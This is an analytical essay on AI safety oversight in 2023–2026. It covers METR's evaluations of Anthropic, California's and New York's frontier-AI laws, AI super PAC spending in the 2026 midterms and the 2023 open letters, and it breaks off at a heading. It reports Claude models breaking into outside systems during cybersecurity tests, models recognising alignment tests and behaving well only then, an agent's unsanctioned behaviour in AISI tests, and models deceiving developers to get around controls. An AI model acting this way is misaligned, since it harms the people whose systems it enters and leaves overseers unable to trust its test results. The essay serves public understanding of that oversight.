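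METR has answered these criticisms with explanations and new measurements. In January Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, published a reply to common misreadings, and in March Alexander Barry examined how much the estimates depend on modelling choices. METR addressed the other complaints directly by including longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update. But timing people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and new models may be released before METR has finished.

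### Who uses METR's work, and what changed

METR has used time horizons in risk assessments for developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR projected the trend six months ahead under aggressive assumptions and concluded that further development would pose a low risk if trends held. It also relied on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. METR also advises the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and works with AISI.

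Forecasters use the trend to estimate when agents will be able to do much longer jobs. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 5.1 doublings beyond Opus 4.5's horizon. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach it about 22 months after that model's release, in September 2027. At the 196 days METR estimates for the whole period since 2019, it would take 33 months. A month of real research is rarely one well-defined task with an answer a program can check, so neither date is a forecast of when AI could replace a researcher.

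It is harder to show that a time horizon has changed what a developer did. An incident in 2026 is better evidence of METR's influence. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth break-in in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts.

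METR did not find the fourth case, but Anthropic might well have left those transcripts unexamined if it had not been preparing to show them to someone else. The wider search found no other incident as serious, so the direct safety benefit was modest. Still, the episode suggests that a company checks its own records more carefully when an outsider is about to read them.

METR may have had a larger effect through company policy. It helped develop the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards when tests show that its models have reached certain abilities, and many developers have since adopted such policies. Public pressure might have led them to write safety policies anyway, though perhaps not ones that depend on measured abilities. Under these policies, each company judges whether its own models have reached the thresholds it set, and METR has spent much of 2026 checking Anthropic's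 judgements.

### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5, an unreleased system called Model 2, and older models. Its section on misalignment argues that the risk is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

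Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They did not have the access that began on 15 October, five days before they published. The older terms allowed Anthropic to cut any part of the review or stop it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

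METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did, but other outsiders could not check that judgement.

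A rough calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the chance of serious misalignment is 20%, the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe is 1%, and safeguards fail half the time. The risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. These numbers are invented, but a low rating that depends on limited ability is out of date as soon as the ability improves.

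Good evidence of alignment is also hard to get. In another METR study, researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model may therefore behave well on an alignment test only because it recognises the test.

METR (2026) had earlier reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". After Anthropic revised the report, METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It had no remaining complaint about how the report presented the evidence, but still thought the evidence did not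 adequately support the conclusion. METR had got Anthropic to correct a mistake, which is useful, but a better survey would have taken Anthropic more work.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic then allowed a closer inspection. It had promised this before the October review came out, so the review cannot have caused it. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR for a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published the results on 5 November.

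Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) describes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says they led many people to expect faster progress. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same.

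The finding bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A model crosses it when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought it already had, based on the public version.

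Anthropic removed from that version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable if a faster race is dangerous, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence missing, so readers know roughly what they have to take on trust.

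### Interpreting OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR can sometimes contribute without any special access. On 22 November OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. The measure was log-perplexity, a model's average loss per token on text it has not trained on, in this case OpenAI's own code. A lower number means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wanted developers to use this measure when setting shared safety standards, and thought this benefit outweighed the drawback of giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

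Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

The slopes do not show what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated improvements at once. If so, part of the sudden jump is progress that would otherwise have arrived gradually, and the later slope will not last. gw thought METR was wrong to leave this explanation out, and the explanation seems at least as natural as a lasting sevenfold acceleration.

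The measurement may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, but the second line is based on only a few models.

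Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. The next day METR offered a possible reason why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while two broader measures of ability had not. Its hypothesis, published in a lightly reviewed note, was that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

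Fitting the two lines took METR almost no effort, and others could have done it within days. METR probably contributed by making people notice the change and argue about it sooner. OpenAI had made the more important decision when it published the data.

### The limits of a guest's power

METR needs a company's permission to see inside it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is socially too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these could not audit the company.

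METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that it does not simply approve what it is shown. However, its reviews of the February and August reports all accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have been too trusting, and readers cannot easily tell which because so much of the evidence is secret.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that it is too early to expect auditors to certify AI companies as safe, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against an existing standard, but METR often has to develop the standard during the review. Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence so that many people can examine it. Anthropic's redactions in November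 went against this approach, though METR could at least report that they had happened.

The number of staff also matters. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If METR's six people at the company each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would need almost 13 working years to finish. Anthropic used Claude to go through them. Any evaluator of that size has to rely heavily on AI to search the records, and will often have to use models from the company it is evaluating.

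New models also arrive faster than METR can study them. METR published a short assessment of Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model, and said it would need more hard tasks to find the limits of the model's abilities. If METR had found something alarming, it could have warned Anthropic and the public, but only a government could have ordered the company to withdraw the model, as the Commerce Department did three days later.

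METR probably doesn't speed up or delay AGI by much. A warning from METR could persuade a developer to slow down, while a well-publicised measure of rapid progress could attract investors or make rivals hurry. METR's effect on safety is easier to see, in the corrected survey and the extra transcripts, although neither shows that METR has prevented a serious accident.

### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

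The British government funds AISI, so it does not have to persuade donors, and it can take a worrying result straight to ministers. But like METR, it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, most of which are American. AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it planned to assess those transcripts as well. A nonprofit can therefore prompt the same kind of response from a company as a government institute can.

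Because the state funds AISI, ministers can change what it works on. They did so in 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. METR can choose its own subjects and criticise governments as well as companies, as long as its donors keep funding it. But the two are only partly separate as checks on developers, because AISI is one of METR's donors and METR runs some of its tests with AISI's software.

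## Advocacy groups and AI law: California, New York and the 2026 US midterms

METR can examine a company from the inside only with that company's permission, whereas a legislature can require every large developer to disclose the same information. Small nonprofits helped bring about California's law on frontier AI, the first in an American state, and New York later passed one too. Both laws are much weaker than earlier versions of the proposals. In 2026 the dispute over such laws spread to the congressional elections, where the owners, investors and allies of AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on opposing sides.

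### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill called SB 1047. Californian bills often have outside sponsors, organisations that promote a bill and help its author draft and defend it. SB 1047 had three, all nonprofits: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California and Encode Justice, a youth group that now goes by Encode. His office's launch announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, included endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning.

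The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and costing over $100 million to train. Even if every chip in Harvard's cluster were an H100 running at peak speed, the cluster would need about 17 months to do that much computation, so the bill was unlikely to affect universities. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

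The Senate passed the bill in May and the Assembly in August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Trade associations said it would stifle innovation, and Tech Policy Press reports that several prominent federal politicians from California, including Nancy Pelosi, adopted their argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September.

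The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reproduces Newsom's reasons for the veto. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that took account of how people use a system and were based on evidence about what AI can do. DeepSeek-R1 gives the argument about smaller models some support, since its training used only about a twenty-fifth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. But Newsom signed a bill with the same threshold a year later, so this argument was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. It probably mattered more that the second bill mainly required companies to describe their precautions.

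After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. The new law included all of these except independent evaluation. A few scholars chosen by the governor may therefore have influenced the text as much as any campaign group did.

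### What the second bill kept and dropped

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it with another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
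| Coverage | models over 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train | the same FLOP threshold, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Before training | safety protocol, cybersecurity and full shutdown capability | no separate duty |
| At release | no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | public report, including summaries of risk assessments |
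| Audits | independent auditor | none |
| Cloud companies | checks on customers who might train a covered model | none |
| Supervision | new state board with power to update the rules | reports to existing agencies |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies had already adopted such policies voluntarily, with some help from METR. Each company still writes its own framework, however, and can loosen it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

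The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute in about 13 minutes. Under SB 1047, a first offence could have brought a fine of $100 million if the model had cost $1 billion in compute. But that fine would have applied only to models that caused serious harm or threatened to do so imminently, while SB 53 also penalizes missing documents and false statements.

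Wiener accepted many cuts as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version had required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The final version also removed whistleblower protection from contractors, including outside testers, and required companies to report most kinds of incident only if they cause actual injury or catastrophic harm. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would probably not have qualified. Developers must report an incident without such harm only if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this.

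SB 53 covers some models the public never sees. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This could matter a lot if companies don't release their best research models. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but provides no money for chips.

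Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without a legal minimum, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Trade associations objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They also complained that the revenue threshold ignored small companies with dangerous models. They cited DeepSeek, as the governor's working group had. The criticism is fair, but lowering the threshold would have put more burdens on start-ups, which opponents of SB 1047 had wanted to avoid.

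### How much credit the sponsors deserve

Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three sponsors. The group has an obvious interest in that account, and no public evidence links particular clauses to Encode. But the campaign did have continuity, since Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and was Encode's general counsel by the time SB 53 passed.

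While California's AI safety bill was under negotiation, OpenAI wrote to the governor's office asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined Europe's AI Code of Practice. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. The law contains no such general exemption and lets California accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reports. Encode opposed the exemption, but Wiener and other supporters could well have blocked it without Encode's help.

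By 2025, California was likely to pass some kind of disclosure law even without the sponsors. Newsom had said in his veto message that the state should adopt safety protocols, his working group had proposed a way to do it, and Anthropic was in favour. The sponsors probably made more difference in 2024, because the working group grew out of the veto of SB 1047. If their first campaign brought the law forward by a year, they can take credit for a year of disclosures, though European rules would have produced some of these anyway.

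This is still a lot for a few small organisations to achieve, though Wiener, the legislature and Newsom were all necessary too.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's compromise, SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026.

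The original act would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed both provisions, along with a section protecting whistleblowers. They cut the largest fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a test based on compute spending, which would have covered developers with little revenue, and the act's coverage of models distilled from a frontier model.

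The sponsors kept some rules that are stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, even if it only has good reason to believe one has happened. California allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and will charge large developers for its running costs. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The rulemaking power could be the most valuable concession, because the office can ask for more information without a new vote in the legislature.

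### Three employees and 324 lobbyists

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Eleven large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. If Encode paid each employee a hypothetical $200,000, its yearly payroll would equal less than three days of that spending.

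The comparison overstates the imbalance a little. Encode worked in Sacramento as well as Washington, and much of the companies' lobbying concerns other matters, such as child safety, privacy or energy. The companies' lobbying also doesn't all have the same aims. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in those six months, more than in all of 2025, partly on AI safety standards. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter. Estimates for some companies differ, possibly because they count different subsidiaries or filings. For that quarter, Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google.

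A small group can compensate for some of this by choosing a narrow subject and a willing legislator. Encode needed only one senator to write a bill, and Wiener was prepared to spend two years on it. Encode also had a company on its side in 2025, so its campaign for SB 53 is weak evidence of what three people could do against a united industry. SB 1047, which faced more industry opposition, failed.

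### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI, which also subpoenaed Encode. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which the legislature had not yet passed.

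Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received similar demands in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organisation his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Johnston wrote that he would have answered if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk was funding him, and implied that Musk was not.

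The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoenas in September, but Calvin did not discuss them in detail until SB 53 was law, because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised legitimate questions about whether a competitor was behind it. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards.

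Both accounts are partly convincing. A company can reasonably ask who funds an organisation that has filed a brief in a lawsuit against it. OpenAI is also not on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53, though the change it requested could have weakened the bill considerably. OpenAI's demand for communications about the bill is much harder to justify, since the bill had no obvious connection to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

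Encode said Musk did not fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents. By 10 October it had heard nothing more. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The subpoenas do not seem to have changed SB 53, but they show that a large company can impose legal costs on a small group at little expense to itself. A group without free lawyers might avoid criticising such a company.

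### Two super PAC networks and one primary

The contest over AI law grew much more expensive in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as light national regulation that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

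*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Such a gift can still free up other donations for campaigning. Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

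Neither network gained much from its spending. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate, Bores, still lost. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an opponent of regulation. The attack may still discourage other state legislators from regulating AI, as Bores warned during the campaign. After his defeat he said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which could also be true.

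### The general election and the published totals

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

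Reports of the election give very different sums for this spending, mostly because they count different things:

| Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $21.3 million | both networks' spending for and against Bores |
| $50.7 million | both networks' spending in all primaries |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle |
| about $100 million | Leading the Future's funds at its launch |
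| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs' spending combined |

The $250 million figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). About $170 million of it was cryptocurrency money, and the remaining $80 million is close to the $79 million in White's own tracker. The separate figures for the Bores race add up to about $23 million rather than $21.3 million, perhaps because the sources used different filings or included different committees.

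Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, so it had used nearly $80 million if it received the full $100 million. This is not the same money as White's $79 million, which includes Public First's spending. Taking Public First's $15 million for Bores out of the primary total and adding Leading the Future's $10 million for the general election gives

50.7 − 15 + 10 = 45.7

So at most about $46 million of Leading the Future's money went directly to congressional races, and more than $30 million must have paid for other things, such as state races, general advertising or staff. The network has also routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what the money bought, and a watchdog group says the practice breaks disclosure rules.

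Even a correctly calculated success rate can mislead, because a committee can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with a strategy similar to Leading the Future's, claimed that its candidates won 86 of its 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones.

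### Did small groups win the midterms?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did badly, but that does not make the election a victory for small groups, and Public First is not a small group. At the invented salaries above, its spending on Bores alone would have paid Encode's staff for 25 years. Much of the contest was between people who had made their money from OpenAI and people who had made theirs from its competitor Anthropic.

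Voters also seem to have cared more about data centres than about the dangers of frontier models. On the same day, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links anger over data centres to several Democratic victories. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may have no view on safety audits. Such votes could still affect the timing of AGI more than the state laws do. If enough places refuse data centres, developers will have to build more slowly or go elsewhere, though plenty of places remain.

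The national swing towards the Democrats, who won control of Congress, also makes the groups' influence harder to judge. In the closest races, most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them. If support for AI safety had been a strong advantage, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. The sample is small, but it suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

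Advocates of regulation may still benefit from the result. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from politicians' fear of its money, and that its losses have reduced this fear. The same probably applies to Leading the Future. The White House has been urging Congress to override state AI laws, and a Democratic Congress seems less likely to do so without adding strong federal rules. That would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but small groups did little to bring about the result.

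### What developers do differently

There is little public evidence so far that the laws have changed what developers do. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic's long risk reports go well beyond the summaries the law requires, so SB 53 probably did not cause them. The law may have stopped some company from publishing less, but an outsider could not tell.

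The clearest test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement to assess how well the model could work autonomously over long periods, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. Calvin, who did not find OpenAI's criteria ambiguous, replied that the company seemed to be calling them ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them.

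Before 2026 this dispute would have been about a voluntary promise. Under SB 53 it is about an accusation of breaking the law, which gives a small watchdog group more leverage. But only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for the fine. If the attorney general doesn't sue, the Midas Project has only publicity, as it would have had without the law. Companies can also avoid such disputes by writing vaguer frameworks, and a few accusations like this one may encourage them to do so.

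Neither law is likely to affect when AGI arrives, because neither limits how much compute a developer may use, and a few more lawyers and safety reports cost almost nothing next to a compute budget of tens of billions of dollars. SB 1047 could have had more effect. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. That might have delayed the model's release and slowed the developer's own research.

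The safety benefit depends largely on reports that the public will not see in full. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and their assessments of internal models go to the state in confidence. From January 2027, California's emergency office must give the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. New York's first report is due a year later.

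## Public warnings and forecasts: the 2023 letters and AI 2027

A small group can publish a warning within weeks, while a campaign for a law takes years and needs a willing legislator. In 2023 two nonprofits each published an open letter about advanced AI, ten weeks apart. In 2025 five writers published *AI 2027*, a story with specific dates about how companies might build AI that escapes human control. None of these texts could force a developer to act, so they could work only by changing what powerful people believed or felt free to say.

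### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI developers for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted liability rules for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research and new regulators, according to Fortune (2023). The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped start Skype, co-founded the institute.

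The requested pause was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The letter also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and added, "We agree. That point is now."

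More than 1,100 people signed in the first week, and over 30,000 eventually did. They included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The organisers had to remove some fake signatures. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

All three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, though *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a web forum, noted that none came from Meta. The centre checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

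The centre kept the text short because many experts found it hard to voice such fears, and it wanted to make their concern common knowledge. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues will laugh. Once hundreds of them have signed, she knows that they worry too, and they know that she is aware of it.

A chief executive who signed the pause letter would have promised to give up six months of training, whereas signing the statement required no commitment. This difference probably explains much of the statement's success with people who ran AI companies.

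### Whether anyone stopped training

There is no public evidence that the pause letter delayed any training run. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that it lacked technical nuance and that an early version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. In May he told a Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start GPT-5 in the next six months, but he did not say the letter had changed OpenAI's schedule, and in the same answer he said its framing was wrong. Google announced that month that it was already training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

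Even a pause that every developer respected would have delayed AGI by less than six months. Companies would have gone on buying chips, so only progress in methods could have stopped. With the growth rates used earlier for Muon (compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold), six months without better methods would cost

0.5 × ln 3 ÷ ln 12 = 0.22 years, or 81 days

The real delay would have been shorter still, because the letter allowed smaller experiments, where researchers find most new methods. But the organisers wanted the time mainly for writing safety rules, and a delay of some weeks in 2023 could have been worthwhile if developers had used it for that.

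### From the letters to Bletchley Park

The letters had more effect on what politicians discussed. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament cited the pause letter when they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on AI. They distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist claims but shared its main concern. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October in his speech announcing the AI Safety Institute. A week later he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

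The letters had less influence than this sequence suggests. Governments had another reason to act in 2023, since millions of people had begun using ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out. Five weeks before the extinction statement, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, which later became the institute. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement. He would probably have held some kind of AI summit even without the letters.

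The quotations are better evidence about the subject of the summit. A prime minister who warns of human extinction may be ridiculed, and Sunak could point to hundreds of experts who had already given the same warning. Without the statement, the summit might have dealt more with jobs, bias and misinformation. If the statement made Britain five percentage points more likely to build an institute to test frontier models (an invented figure), it added £5 million of expected public spending on safety, counting only the first £100 million. That is surely far more than it cost to write one sentence and collect the signatures.

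The focus on safety did not last everywhere. France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The AI safety institutes survived, though Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of theirs.

### How *AI 2027* was made

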